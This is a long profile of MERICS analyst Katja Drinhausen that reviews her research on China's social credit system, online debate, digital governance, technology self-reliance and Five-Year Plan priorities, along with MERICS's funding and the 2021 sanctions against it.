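# Katja Drinhausen: analyst of Chinese law, politics and digital governance at MERICS

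## Training, work in Beijing and the move to MERICS

Katja Drinhausen is an analyst of Chinese law and politics who heads the Politics and Society program at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. Her best-known research is on the social credit system, a set of Chinese policies for recording whether companies, people and public bodies comply with laws and obligations, and rewarding or punishing them accordingly. More broadly, she studies how the Chinese Communist Party governs through law, data collection, security institutions and control of public speech.

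China is a party-state, meaning that Communist Party bodies direct the government, the courts and the legislature. The Party sets the direction of policy at plenums, which are full meetings of its Central Committee, and some of Drinhausen's work on technology policy starts from plenum documents. Five-Year Plans set the country's economic and social priorities, and the fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030.

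### Sinology, law and the Beijing years

Drinhausen studied Sinology, the academic study of China, at the universities of Leipzig and Erlangen-Nuremberg, and took a master's degree in law (LL.M.) at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. MERICS's staff page, *Katja Drinhausen*, describes the LL.M. as a degree in international law with a focus on Chinese and international public law. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) biography, also titled *Katja Drinhausen*, gives the focus as international human rights law and Chinese public law. The USCC advises the US Congress and took testimony from Drinhausen in 2024. The two descriptions are compatible, because human rights law is a branch of public international law, but the USCC's is narrower and a better guide to her later work. MERICS now lists human rights and policy towards minorities among her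 fields. Chinese public law covers how the state organises itself and deals with citizens and companies, and understanding social credit requires reading a good deal of it.

In Beijing she worked as a researcher and project manager for the Hanns Seidel Foundation, tracking the development of Chinese law, governance and civil society. The foundation is close to Bavaria's Christian Social Union. Germany's political foundations are each close to a party and receive most of their funding from public money. Abroad they run training, seminars and exchanges with local partners, and report home on the host country's politics. In China the partners were largely state bodies and universities. Working for a political foundation was a common route into the field. Christina Sadeler, now a colleague and frequent co-author, worked at and later headed the Beijing office of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which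 is close to the German Greens, between 2011 and 2019, according to MERICS's *Christina Sadeler*.

China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations (NGOs), in force since 1 January 2017, changed the terms of such work. It put foreign NGOs under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. To open a permanent office, an organisation must first find a Chinese state body to sponsor it, then register with the police and submit annual plans. An organisation without an office must work through a Chinese partner and file each temporary activity. Police may inspect premises and question staff, and the law forbids political activity without clearly defining it. Foreign groups whose legal status had been unclear could now obtain a firm one, but a sponsor could refuse to back work on a topic it disliked. On a MERICS podcast in May 2018, Jessica Batke described small NGOs as particularly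 vulnerable under the law.

Drinhausen decided to leave China in 2018, after twelve years in the country. The fullest public account of the decision is Table.Media's profile *Katja Drinhausen* (2022), which opens with the state of public debate and does not mention the NGO law there. Drinhausen told the outlet that discussion on the Chinese internet had taken off in the late 2000s, but that room for debate had "narrowed more and more since Xi Jinping took office". She had lived in China since about 2006 and saw both periods at first hand, which makes her a useful witness to the change, though her remark is one person's impression.

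### At MERICS

Drinhausen joined MERICS in 2018. She was still a senior analyst in 2021, according to the institute's podcast *#122 Katja Drinhausen on the CCP and digitalization*. By August 2022 she was "Head of Program Public Policy and Society" in MERICS's *China's domestic debates, with Kristin Shi-Kupfer and Katja Drinhausen*. The program has since changed its name, and she still headed it in June 2026.

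The program covers China's domestic politics. Its head's fields include the merging of Party and state bodies, the writing of Party rule into law, surveillance, ideology and patriotic education. MERICS's *Party and State* page lists Alexander Davey, Nis Grünberg and Sadeler as further experts in this area. Their work also covers social and environmental policy and relations between state and society.

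MERICS dates from 15 November 2013. By its tenth anniversary it had more than 40 employees from some 15 countries and a second office in Brussels, according to its *Getting China right* (2023). Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, is its sole shareholder and was its only funder until 2018. The foundation supplied 66 percent of a budget of about 3.48 million euros in 2023, by MERICS's own figures, and 52.6 percent of about 3.96 million in 2024, according to MERICS's *Transparency*. Governments provided much of the rest. The German government decided in 2024 to pay 500,000 euros a year in institutional support, and France and Japan support the research through what MERICS calls a strategic partnership. Fees from 56 member organisations and companies came to about 240,000 euros.

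*Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), MERICS's entry in the German Lobby Register, breaks down the institute's public funding for 2025. MERICS received up to 470,000 euros from the German Foreign Office, up to 170,000 from the research ministry, up to 50,000 from the European Commission and up to 160,000 from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Part of the British money was for a project described only as internal and confidential. MERICS also names Drinhausen as one of six employees who speak to politicians and officials on its behalf. It classes this as passing on research findings and lists no bill or regulation that it is trying to change.

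MERICS's rules, set out in *Governance*, bar the institute from taking money that comes with control over the direction or findings of research, and make authors solely responsible for their conclusions. Nothing in the accounts suggests that a funder has shaped a result. But several of the governments that pay for the research also use it to make policy on China, and a division head from the German Foreign Office sits on the advisory board. Readers have reason to keep these ties in mind when the work discusses European interests. These ties matter less when it interprets a Chinese regulation, because anyone who reads Chinese can check the interpretation against the text.

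### The sanctions of March 2021

On 22 March 2021 the European Union sanctioned Chinese officials over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, in north-west China. China imposed its own sanctions the same day. The Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant EU Entities and Personnel* (2021) listed ten people and four entities, including five members of the European Parliament, the German scholar Adrian Zenz and MERICS. The ministry said they all "severely harm China's sovereignty and interests and maliciously spread lies and disinformation". It barred the ten people and their families from entering mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted business with China for them and for companies and institutions associated with them.

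The announcement named no MERICS employee and cited none of the institute's publications, so there is no specific claim against which to test the charge of disinformation. MERICS (2021) replied that it "very much regrets this decision and rejects the allegations", and that it would continue to publish fact-based analysis and look for opportunities for dialogue. Directors of other European institutes protested in the *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (2021), published by SWP, a Berlin foreign policy research institute. They said the list went beyond politicians and officials to include people and institutions central to European research on China. The choice of MERICS also surprised outsiders. Quartz described it as a middle-of-the-road think tank, but noted that the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, had accused it of anti-China rhetoric.

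Beijing may have reconsidered the sanctions fairly soon. In November 2021 an unofficial Chinese delegation that included a former ambassador met MERICS in Berlin, and the talks are understood to have touched on withdrawing them, as Lo reported in *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'*. The visit coincided with an EU decision to extend its own measures, and the talks led to nothing. In spring 2025 China lifted sanctions on sitting members and committees of the European Parliament, as the European Parliament announced in *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. Restrictions on former members and on MERICS stayed in place, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025).

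### Public role

Drinhausen writes long reports and shorter comments on the news, and gives brief television interviews. The reports usually have several authors. One on Chinese social media, dated 21 February 2025, is by Drinhausen, Sadeler and Kristin Shi-Kupfer, a professor at Trier University. On 25 August 2020, two months after Beijing imposed its security law on Hong Kong, MERICS published "Hong Kong: First repress, then remold", a comment by Drinhausen and Thomas des Garets Geddes. The German news channel ntv interviewed Drinhausen about repression in Xinjiang on 6 September 2020.

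On 19 June 2023, around the German-Chinese government consultations, MERICS issued a joint press statement with Drinhausen and three colleagues. She also appears on the institute's podcast as a guest and co-author of the study under discussion, as in the 4 March 2025 episode on how Beijing manages online debate. She gives expert testimony least often, and her 2024 appearance before the USCC, on national security and information control, was her first there.

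### Studying debate inside China

Since 2022 a large share of the reports has come from China Spektrum, a joint project of MERICS and the China Institute at Trier University. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, the political foundation close to Germany's liberal Free Democrats, funds the project, and its lead researchers, Drinhausen and Shi-Kupfer, introduced it. The project's founders acknowledge that censorship has tightened for a decade but say that a diverse spectrum of opinion survives, a premise somewhat at odds with the remark to Table.Media.

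The researchers follow discussions on platforms such as Weibo, a microblogging service, and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and read them alongside academic articles, media reports and government documents. *Debates beyond the party line*, the first report, by Shi-Kupfer, Drinhausen and Sophie Reiß, explains this method. The project's early work covered the war in Ukraine, the Shanghai lockdown, women's rights and the state's action against technology companies. Later reports, which MERICS lists in *China Debates*, covered topics as varied as food security, ChatGPT and equality for children born outside marriage. This kind of research also requires less travel than interviews or fieldwork, which is useful for an institute under Chinese sanctions.

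The February 2025 report, *China's fragile online spaces for debate*, sets out the method most fully. Drinhausen, Sadeler and Shi-Kupfer argue that policy analysis relies too heavily on Xi's directives and on government measures, which show what the leadership wants but little about how its policies are working. They look instead at where the official account differs from what experts and citizens write. They also treat censorship as information, because the topics the authorities delete are ones that worry them.

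In the summer of 2024, people again used the phrase "garbage time of history" to express pessimism about China's prospects, and articles soon appeared attacking both the phrase and the people who used it. In December, speeches on the bleak job market by Gao Shanwen and Fu Peng, chief economists at two securities firms, spread widely, and censors deleted them almost as fast as people shared them. Zhu Hengpeng, deputy director of an economics institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also came under investigation that year for remarks in private chat groups.

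The authorities sometimes responded with more than censorship. Chinese media and online forums exposed a pattern of indebted local governments raising money by fining small private companies. Censors cut back some of the criticism, but the central planning agency also issued a guideline against "profit-driven inspections". Drinhausen and the co-authors argue that such cases show the leadership seeks legitimacy partly by responding to public feeling. The sequence fits that reading but does not prove it, because Beijing had its own reasons to worry about local debt and the business climate.

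The report counts more than 19 violent attacks on bystanders in 2024, with 63 dead. People online called the attacks "revenge on society". Authorities told local police and neighbourhood officials to look out for residents with no spouse, job or stable income, and for those who had suffered one of "five frustrations", which ranged from failed investments to mental illness. Despite heavy censorship, some users complained that the monitoring would fall on people already under economic stress, an objection that an analyst reading only the official instructions would have missed.

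The method is limited because researchers can read only posts that censors left up or had not yet reached, written by people who chose to post. These posts can establish that a view exists, and often what arguments people make for it, but not how many people hold it. Drinhausen, Sadeler and Shi-Kupfer nonetheless conclude that the debates "show public confidence in the economy and job market has not recovered", a claim about the general public that would need surveys or spending data to support it. The deletion of a post is better evidence that it worried officials than that it was true.

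On 1 August 2025, Drinhausen and Sadeler published the comment "The end of globalization as we know it", on how Chinese experts and internet users argued about the trade war with the United States. Three months later, Davey, Sadeler, Shi-Kupfer and Wutao Wen wrote in MERICS's *China's domestic debates under the shadow of geopolitics* (2025) that some citizens had called for patriotic consumption while others were critical. They also found that geopolitics was entering domestic online discussion more than ever that year, and that people linked international tensions to problems in their own lives.

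## The social credit system: records of compliance, not one score for each citizen

In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) describe social credit as a "system of systems", a loose collection of databases, lists and local schemes for tracking compliance. They found no single government score for each citizen that rises and falls with behaviour and determines what the person may do, and no plan to create one, though many people outside China believe that such a score exists.

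Vincent Brussee was then an analyst at MERICS. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office supported the research with a grant. MERICS's web edition, *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, is marked as updated on 9 May 2022, but its figures stop at 2020.

The belief in a single score had several sources. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its main blueprint for the system in 2014 with an end date of 2020, and foreign media took this to mean that one integrated system would start in 2020. Alibaba's Sesame Credit, a commercial rating for users of its payment service, gave individuals a number, and many people confused it with the state's system. Some cities also ran points schemes.

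The claim that no score was planned holds for the 2014 blueprint, but Brussee acknowledges in *China's social credit score* that in late 2016 the State Council said it would explore a "personal integrity score management system". Even an earlier MERICS report, by Mareike Ohlberg, Bertram Lang and Shazeda Ahmed, appears on the website ChinaFile with a description of a system designed to "monitor and rate citizens and companies".

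### From a violation to a blacklist and back

The system grew out of attempts in the early 1990s to build credit ratings for bank lending, especially in rural areas where borrowers had no financial records. From 2011 the government greatly expanded its purpose. Food scandals, pollution and fraud had convinced many Chinese people that they lived in a low-trust society. Offenders punished in one place could often carry on in another, so officials wanted a record that would follow them.

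By 2021, the system involved 47 institutions. The State Council coordinates them, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, leads the work with the central bank. Ministries, courts and local governments supply most of the records. Only Communist Party organisations are exempt.

Officials attach each record to an identification number. People already had these numbers, and the state has issued standard codes to companies, public bodies and non-governmental organisations, including foreign ones. A company's file holds its basic details, permits and administrative penalties, any irregularities, and any entry on a blacklist or a "red list" of those with good records. Anyone can look up much of this on Credit China, a government website.

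Suppose that a regulator catches a food company selling unsafe products and fines it. The fine goes into the company's file, and its size determines how long the public can see it. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025), a law firm's summary of rules in force since 1 April 2026, gives three levels:

| Level | Typical trigger | Time on public view |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Warning or small fine | Up to three months, or not at all |
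| General | Large fine or confiscated earnings | Three months to one year |
| Serious | Very large fine, lost licence or blacklisting | One to three years |

Blacklisting is a separate and more severe step. Under guidelines that Drinhausen and Brussee describe, the regulator can blacklist only for a serious violation of the law with a grave consequence, such as a major threat to health and safety or disruption of the market. Selling food that poisons people would plausibly qualify, but a labelling error should not.

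Once the company is on the list, other agencies add their own penalties. The Party and the State Council set out the current restrictions in their *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025). Authorities may refuse the company government funds and tax breaks, keep it out of public tenders, and stop it from issuing shares or bonds. They can also penalize its legal representative and the employees directly responsible.

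To clear its record, the company must wait out the minimum period, correct the violation, pay what it owes and sign a public commitment. It applies through Credit China, which forwards the request to the authority that made the entry. According to CMS, an answer is due within ten working days, with ten more for complex cases. A company that submits false documents gets a new entry for three years and cannot have the original one removed during that time.

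For individuals the system is mostly about debt. When a person loses a lawsuit and does not pay, and the court finds that they could, it can put their name on a national list of judgment defaulters. Airlines and railways then refuse them flights and high-speed train tickets. Paying the debt is the normal way off the list. In 2019 a court in Wuhan published a batch of such names, and one debtor could not leave the country over an unpaid 593.55 yuan, less than 100 US dollars. Drinhausen and Brussee use the case to show how small debtors end up on the same blacklist as firms that have defaulted on billions. (Their main text calls the debtor a company, but the headline in their endnote refers to a person.)

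Public bodies have files too, mainly for unpaid debts and broken contracts. In 2021 the authorities relied more on assessing these bodies than on punishing them. The 2025 *Opinions* are stricter on paper. For example, a local government that breaks its promises to investors should lose access to certain state funds and pilot projects.

### What the documents and lists show

Drinhausen and Brussee worked mainly from published rules. They collected 1,456 documents that national and provincial authorities issued between 2003 and 2020, along with about 1,000 from selected cities. They then counted mentions of different groups in the national and provincial documents. Companies made up 73.3 percent of the mentions, government entities 13.3 percent, individuals 10.3 percent and social organisations 3.3 percent.

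This is good evidence of what officials were trying to regulate but weaker evidence of whom they punished, so for that the authors used news coverage and official monthly reports from 2018 and 2019. They estimate that blacklists covered 1 to 2 percent of companies a year, 0.15 to 0.3 percent of citizens and less than 0.1 percent of government entities.

The percentages can mislead because China has far more people than companies. In a population of about 1.4 billion, 0.15 to 0.3 percent is 2.1 to 4.2 million people, while 1 to 2 percent of the roughly 40 million companies registered at the time is 400,000 to 800,000. A company was several times more likely than a person to be on a blacklist, but the lists probably included more people than companies. This is consistent with the report's claim that companies are the main target, but a reader who remembers only the 73.3 percent will underestimate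 how many individuals the system affects.

The authors also compiled local data from 28 "model cities", which the government chose in 2018 and 2019 to test the system. Just over 700,000 people and companies there were on blacklists. Between 70 and 90 percent of the listings concerned judgment defaulters.

Much of the technology was basic. Some cities uploaded their lists as spreadsheets, or even as images. Many model cities boasted of holding more than a billion pieces of information, but by the report's count they had at most one or two items of real credit data per resident. Some sectoral blacklist databases shared only 10 to 25 percent of their records with the central databases, according to Trivium China, a consultancy cited in the report. One foreign company was listed for a serious offence on one official platform but had a clean record on another.

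Local standards varied just as much. Jiangsu province rated companies' environmental conduct on a 12-point scale, started each company at nine points and took off a point for a warning. Wuhan started companies at 100 out of 100 and did not count warnings. Ningbo's rules let its environmental department blacklist a company for any violation the department "believes" should count.

The authors trace this disorder to the system's flexibility. Ministries and local governments can issue their own rules, which lets them apply social credit to a new problem within weeks. During the Covid-19 pandemic, cities blacklisted people who evaded quarantine or hid their travel history. The authorities also used this flexibility to give debtors a grace period. But some cities blacklisted residents for not wearing a mask, and Anqing listed someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting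 a suspected Covid patient. Social credit had no settled definition from which people could have predicted these penalties.

### The points pilots

Local points schemes came closest to the popular image of one score for each citizen. Forty-three cities launched social credit pilots from 2014, and some included scores for residents. Brussee reports that Suining deducted points for petitioning the government and for comments online, and Rongcheng for littering or jaywalking. Suzhou planned to penalise people who cheated in online games, but never did.

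These schemes were also controversial in China, where official media objected that they restricted citizens' legal rights or tracked behaviour unrelated to credit. In 2019 the central authorities declared that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens. Wenzhou replaced its earlier plans with a rewards-only scheme that year, and Rongcheng made participation voluntary in 2021.

The remaining city schemes resembled airline loyalty programmes, and few people joined. About 15 percent of Hangzhou residents had activated an account, compared with 5 percent in Xiamen and 1.5 percent in Wuhu. Cities used different criteria and, apart from a few conversion agreements, did not share scores.

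The retreat is strong evidence that the pilots were not trials for a national score. It also shows that the foreign reports had some basis, since some local officials tried to score private conduct until Beijing stopped them.

### Surveillance and arbitrary use

Larry Catá Backer, a law professor at Pennsylvania State University, argues in a commentary on the 2025 *Opinions* that social credit at its most ambitious aimed to turn social relations into data and push everyone towards an official ideal of conduct. Backer thinks competition between officials for control of the data and penalties defeated that plan, but that the government's aims still go beyond the market. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, likewise finds that social credit is an ideological project but fragmented in practice.

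Drinhausen and Brussee answer that China's political surveillance takes place outside the social credit system. The police run camera networks such as Skynet and Sharp Eyes, and in Xinjiang they also run a data platform that combines information on residents. These projects are more covert, more invasive and less bound by law than social credit, which has public rules and many public records. Brussee adds that a government with tools for suppressing particular dissidents has little reason to score everyone when most people already behave as it wants.

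That is persuasive about the system's purpose, but less so about its limits. The report itself says social credit can draw on other digital monitoring to detect violations, and officials can misuse a blacklist without a surveillance system. In Inner Mongolia, authorities threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school over compulsory teaching in Mandarin. Some schools refused to admit the children of listed debtors.

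The authors point out that a system for enforcing every law also enforces censorship rules and other repressive ones. They warn of an "acute risk" that officials will apply the word "credit" arbitrarily and impose disproportionate punishments, and they found safeguards against wrongful listing underdeveloped. In a Chinese newspaper survey they cite, 83.9 percent of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it.

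Critics are right that social credit can threaten rights, though they are wrong that it gives every citizen a single score and, on the report's evidence, wrong to treat it as the centre of Chinese surveillance. Only a small share of people are on blacklists, but this does not rule out such a threat, because a public blacklist is also meant to influence people who are not on it. Drinhausen and Brussee describe deterrence as one of the system's main purposes.

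### Integration since 2021

The report, subtitled "From fragmentation towards integration", forecast that Beijing would streamline the system slowly while keeping some local flexibility. It also forecast that a national social credit law would take years, which was, if anything, optimistic.

The NDRC and the central bank published a draft social credit law for comment in November 2022. It offered legal definitions and common rules for applying the system, according to Huld's *Building China's Social Credit System*. Table.Media's *New social credit law* (2022) called it an "initial trial balloon". In September 2023 the national legislature put the law in the second tier of its five-year plan, among bills to take up "when the conditions become ripe", in the translation by NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. The law was still not in force in January 2026, and it is not in the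 NPC Standing Committee's *2026 Legislative Work Plan*, even among the bills in preparation. Bills can still be added to the plan, but the legislature has evidently not made this one a priority.

Integration has moved faster through administrative documents. The 2025 *Opinions* make data sharing the default. They also tighten the grounds for punishment by requiring any penalty that reduces someone's rights or adds to their duties to rest on a law, an administrative regulation or a local regulation. This partly addresses the concern raised in the report about arbitrary use, but it does not guarantee uniform treatment, because local legislatures can still write their own penalties and a policy document from the Party leadership is enough to allow blacklisting in a new field.

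The *Opinions* did extend the system to new fields, adding blacklists for property, the internet, recruitment and long-term energy contracts. The report had predicted that officials would keep putting the system to new uses as their priorities changed.

The *Opinions* confirm the retreat from punitive scoring of individuals. Local authorities may still rate people, but only to reward them, and may not use private information or data unrelated to credit. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) likewise reported that there was still no comprehensive score, but also that citizens were no better protected from state control.

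Drinhausen and Brussee found no unified company score in 2021, but their description has since become dated. A national standard for company ratings took effect on 1 June 2025, according to Zumholz's *Comprehensive Score* (2025). On 29 March 2026, the State Council's General Office issued its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*. Under the plan, the NDRC rates companies' overall compliance, ministries rate them within each industry, and both normally use grades from A to D. A company with a D overall cannot get an A in its industry. Regulators use the industry grades to decide how closely to supervise a company, and banks may consult the results when they set loan terms.

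A good grade does not necessarily mean good conduct. Brussee noted that Alibaba held the highest possible rating in Zhejiang province despite its monopolistic behaviour.

The same plan shows that the system remained fragmented. Ministries have until the end of 2026 to find and clear up company ratings that local governments run without following national industry rules, so the earlier guidelines evidently had not fixed the problem. The national platform also still needs approval from the body that supplied a rating before sharing it with other departments. No newer figures show whether more than 10 to 25 percent of records from the weakest sectors now reach the central databases.

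In 2021 the authors reported that Beijing had kept technology companies out of the official system, apart from contracts to build its platforms. But the 2026 plan encourages online platforms to use official ratings, send more customers to trustworthy businesses and jointly restrict untrustworthy ones. This shifts some penalties to private companies, and businesses may find these harder to challenge than official ones.

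### The European ban on social scoring

While China was abandoning punitive scores for citizens, European politicians were debating how to ban them. Brussee quotes claims from parliamentary debates in Europe and from online commentary, including one that anyone whose score fell to 950 would undergo re-education. Speakers often used China as a warning about technology at home. Brussee objects that this turned the country into an abstract opposite of Europe and drew attention away from the surveillance that people in China do face. In November 2021, China and the other members of UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring.

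The European Commission proposed a ban on social scoring in its draft AI Act in April 2021, a month after the MERICS report came out. The draft ban covered only scoring by or for public authorities, but the final one, which has applied since 2 February 2025, also covers private companies. It prohibits AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to harmful treatment in an unrelated context or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Ordinary credit checks remain legal.

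Most of the system that Drinhausen and Brussee describe would fall outside this ban. The ban protects people, while the new grades apply to companies. Judges and officials also compile the blacklists largely by hand. Suining's old practice of deducting points for petitions is much closer to what the law forbids, if an AI system did the scoring. A debtor who cannot board a high-speed train also suffers a penalty in an unrelated part of life, but because of a court's decision, not a score.

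## Digital government, technology policy and AI

Social credit is one part of a much larger effort to govern with data. Drinhausen and John Lee, then also an analyst at MERICS, describe it in *The CCP in 2021*, a chapter in a MERICS volume on the Communist Party's next century. They cover digital public services, control of the internet and of people's movements, and the drive to depend less on foreign technology. In their account, the leadership wants to use digital technology both to win public support through better services and to detect and contain threats to Party rule.

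### Public services and personal data

Many of the gains they describe are practical. By 2021 the government had issued digital social security cards to more than 460 million people. The card makes it easier to claim benefits outside one's home region, which matters in a country with over 200 million internal migrants. Residents of Fuzhou could use one app to buy bus tickets, pay for electricity or a doctor's visit, and start a business. A national e-government system, in development since 2016, aims to spare people repeat visits to government offices, which saves much time where the nearest office is far away.

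Drinhausen and Lee put China ahead of many Western states in this field. Businesses also benefited from nearly a billion internet users and about 819,000 5G base stations. Online shopping brought cheaper goods and faster delivery to the countryside, though networks and digital skills there lagged behind those in the cities. Elderly, disabled and poor people often struggled with services that had moved online. Most of the chapter's figures count cards, users and base stations, so they are better evidence of the systems' reach than of how much easier it became to get a benefit or see a doctor.

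Officials also wanted to link their databases. They hoped that shared data and AI would help agencies decide who deserved a licence or public money, and predict risks ranging from pollution to political unrest. The same database can help an agency find both families in need and people likely to protest.

Companies and public offices collected too much personal data and leaked some of it. In a 2019 survey cited in the chapter, more than 77 percent of internet users said this had affected them. China was drafting its first Personal Information Protection Law at the time, and Drinhausen and Lee expected new rules on privacy, facial recognition and AI to bind mainly private companies. They expected government departments to face stricter standards than before, but looser ones than businesses, with broad exemptions for national and public security. The law, which took effect in November 2021,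 covers state bodies but lets them process data for their legal duties without a person's consent.

### Cyber sovereignty and surveillance

Cyber sovereignty is the claim that each state may control the internet, data and online content within its territory. China began to shut out the major foreign platforms in the mid-2000s. Domestic companies replaced them and must police their own users to stay in business. The state enforces this through licences, content reviews and Party committees inside the companies.

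The authorities apply this control selectively. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they contained criticism of the government's response but placed no such limits on nationalist anger, including calls to boycott international companies.

China's pursuit of data sovereignty creates problems for businesses. Chinese law gives state bodies access to data they consider politically necessary and requires companies to store certain data in the country. Companies therefore have trouble moving data across borders, and trial schemes in free-trade zones only partly solve the problem. Drinhausen and Lee add that the state's broad right to demand information has hurt Chinese companies abroad, where Huawei, ZTE and ByteDance have faced growing suspicion.

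Offline, cameras cover most public spaces, including buses, schools, places of worship and bars, and long-distance train and bus passengers must show identification. Control is tightest in minority regions such as Xinjiang and Tibet. In Xinjiang, the authorities forced people to install spyware on their phones, and officials used apps to add information to the police data platform. The chapter links this technology to the extralegal detention of more than a million people since 2016.

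Drinhausen and Lee found that many local surveillance projects had relatively little automation, although outside observers often imagine a system that watches everyone automatically. Police, Party officials and neighbourhood workers still gathered much of the information and used digital tools to record it and act on it. The government was pushing for common standards and better links between databases.

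That description needs updating, though it is hard to say by how much. Weber (2025) argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that AI can reduce the Party's reliance on human police, but that a huge and inventive population will remain unpredictable. In May 2026 a pseudonymous cybersecurity researcher, NetAskari, described an unsecured police platform for tracking foreigners, with a tab for files on journalists. According to Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, the system combines varied data, including train seats and facial recognition at ski resorts, into a single profile. This suggests that the authorities have made progress in linking data, at least for a group they watch closely. However, the evidence is one researcher's account of one platform, and the platform's lack of security gives some reason to doubt the authorities' technical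 skill.

The chapter cites an estimate that China spent about 6.6 billion US dollars on censorship in 2020. Drinhausen and Lee read the spending as a sign of how much the leadership fears its own society, and argue that the money could have gone towards reducing causes of discontent such as inequality and gaps in welfare. The sum is less than five dollars per person, so it would not have paid for much welfare. The full cost of surveillance and policing is far higher, and a figure for that would strengthen the argument about priorities.

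### Self-reliance in technology

Xi has called foreign control of core technologies China's "greatest hidden danger". Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had already alarmed the leadership, and US export controls later cut Huawei off from important suppliers. Huawei responded by working with Chinese partners and investing in smaller companies that might replace foreign suppliers. In October 2020 the Central Committee called self-reliance in science and technology a "strategic support" for national development.

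Drinhausen and Lee did not think the leadership expected, or even wanted, complete self-sufficiency. China still needed foreign technology, research ties and export markets. It aimed to reduce its dependence on other countries while increasing their dependence on China. Drinhausen and Lee judged that China could probably supply itself in most digital fields, though with products that trailed the world's best. They doubted that it would resolve the tension between control and openness by 2035.

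The part about dependence has held up well. In 2025 Beijing used its position in rare earths, metals that many industries need, as leverage over other countries. The judgement about performance now fits chips better than AI models. Kynge's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Chinese models as catching up with American rivals. But in March 2026 Wendy Chang, who covers AI at MERICS, wrote in a comment in MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* collection that Beijing was balancing self-reliance against AI growth by taking Nvidia's H200 chips. Beijing's willingness to buy American chips is the sort of compromise that Drinhausen and Lee had described.

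### Technology and household welfare

Drinhausen's later work on the plenums deals largely with whether the leadership puts self-reliance, pensions, health care or schools first in its spending.

The Third Plenum of July 2024 produced some 300 measures to be completed by 2029. They included better social security, help for rural migrants, jobs for graduates and fairer treatment of private companies. In *Having it both ways*, published in *The Diplomat* on 1 August 2024, Drinhausen, Max Zenglein and Rebecca Arcesati doubted that much of this would happen. Zenglein was an economist at MERICS, and Arcesati works there on technology and AI.

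One reason they gave was that the pledges competed with Xi's high-tech programme for money and attention, a conflict the plenum's documents hardly acknowledged. The Party had also promised a long list of reforms in 2013, and those on migration, welfare and public finance often stalled because resources were short or vested interests resisted. Finally, Xi's personal statement on the resolution confirmed that science and technology came first, and the authors expected officials to take their priorities from it.

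However, the resolution put relatively little emphasis on technological self-reliance, a fixture of policy for years, and promised scientists more autonomy. Drinhausen and colleagues interpreted this as a tactical omission rather than a change of course. That reading is hard to test on its own, because both emphasis and silence would count as signs of the same policy. But self-reliance was prominent again at the next plenum, which supports their interpretation.

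In *The 4th Plenum of the CCP Central Committee*, Drinhausen and Brown (2025) briefed journalists four days before the meeting opened. They expected the new Five-Year Plan to focus on manufacturing, technological leadership, managing risk, and coordinating development with security. They also expected it to include measures against inequality, mainly to raise consumption.

Drinhausen first assessed the plenum's results in MERICS's *China doubles down on innovation course* on 24 October 2025. She called the coming plan a "straight continuation" of existing priorities and said the leadership believed it had to lead a new technological revolution. In its communique, the plenum called for higher consumption and better livelihoods, and said that new demand would create new supply and vice versa. But Drinhausen thought this "rings a bit hollow", because welfare and employment "seemed more like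 an afterthought in the initial communique". She also noted that the leadership did not want to abandon traditional manufacturing, no doubt partly to protect jobs, so industrial policy and household interests overlap to some extent.

Global Times' *China's 15th Five-Year Plan to chart a path for high-quality, shared development* (2025), published as the plenum opened, by contrast presented domestic consumption as the future main pillar of growth, supported by rising incomes and better social security. Technological self-reliance came second. Xinhua's *How China's leadership sees domestic, global landscapes for country's development* (2025) explained that the Party leadership's proposal described a period in which opportunities exist alongside risks and unforeseen factors are increasing. This outlook helps explain why the leadership treats secure supply chains as urgent, but it does not settle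 whether additional money should go to households or industry.

### The plan of 2026

China's legislature approved the final plan in March 2026. Bert Hofman, a senior associate fellow at MERICS, found few major surprises in its roughly 80,000 characters, according to RealClearWorld's *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan* (2026). Drinhausen's forecast of continuity was therefore right, but it was fairly safe because the plenum had already set the plan's direction.

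The plan's ranking of priorities also mostly supports Drinhausen. It aims to make China stronger and more self-sufficient in AI through better science, hardware and software. It also promotes seven other emerging sectors and a group of "future industries" such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion. MERICS judged the welfare agenda positive but less ambitious than the technological one. "Afterthought" described the first communique and would be too harsh for the plan itself. *Domestic obstacles, global opportunities* (Mischer and Brown, 2026) lists a stronger domestic market among the plan's key priorities, and the government has since published separate plans for education and consumption.

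MERICS attributes the modest welfare agenda to tight public finances, which might mean the leadership cannot afford more. The budget is a better test of the leadership's priorities because it requires choosing what to fund. According to MERICS, Andreas Mischer wrote in April 2026 that the year's budget favoured technology even though public finances were stretched.

The 2024 article's strongest claim has held up less well. Drinhausen and colleagues wrote that Beijing was committed to export-driven growth and had reversed its promises of a consumption-led economy. But MERICS's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan + German Chancellor Merz's visit to China* reported that by early 2026 Xi had issued a directive to make domestic demand a major driver of growth. Beijing still made the promise, but there is little sign that it has kept it. In July 2026 two MERICS analysts, Esther Goreichy and Sophia Pradels,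 concluded that Beijing was failing to deal with weak demand. Most of these judgements come from Drinhausen's colleagues. Outside MERICS, the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, found that the Party's proposal contained few credible measures to revive the broader economy, and considered this a bigger handicap than Western technology controls.

### Drinhausen on AI

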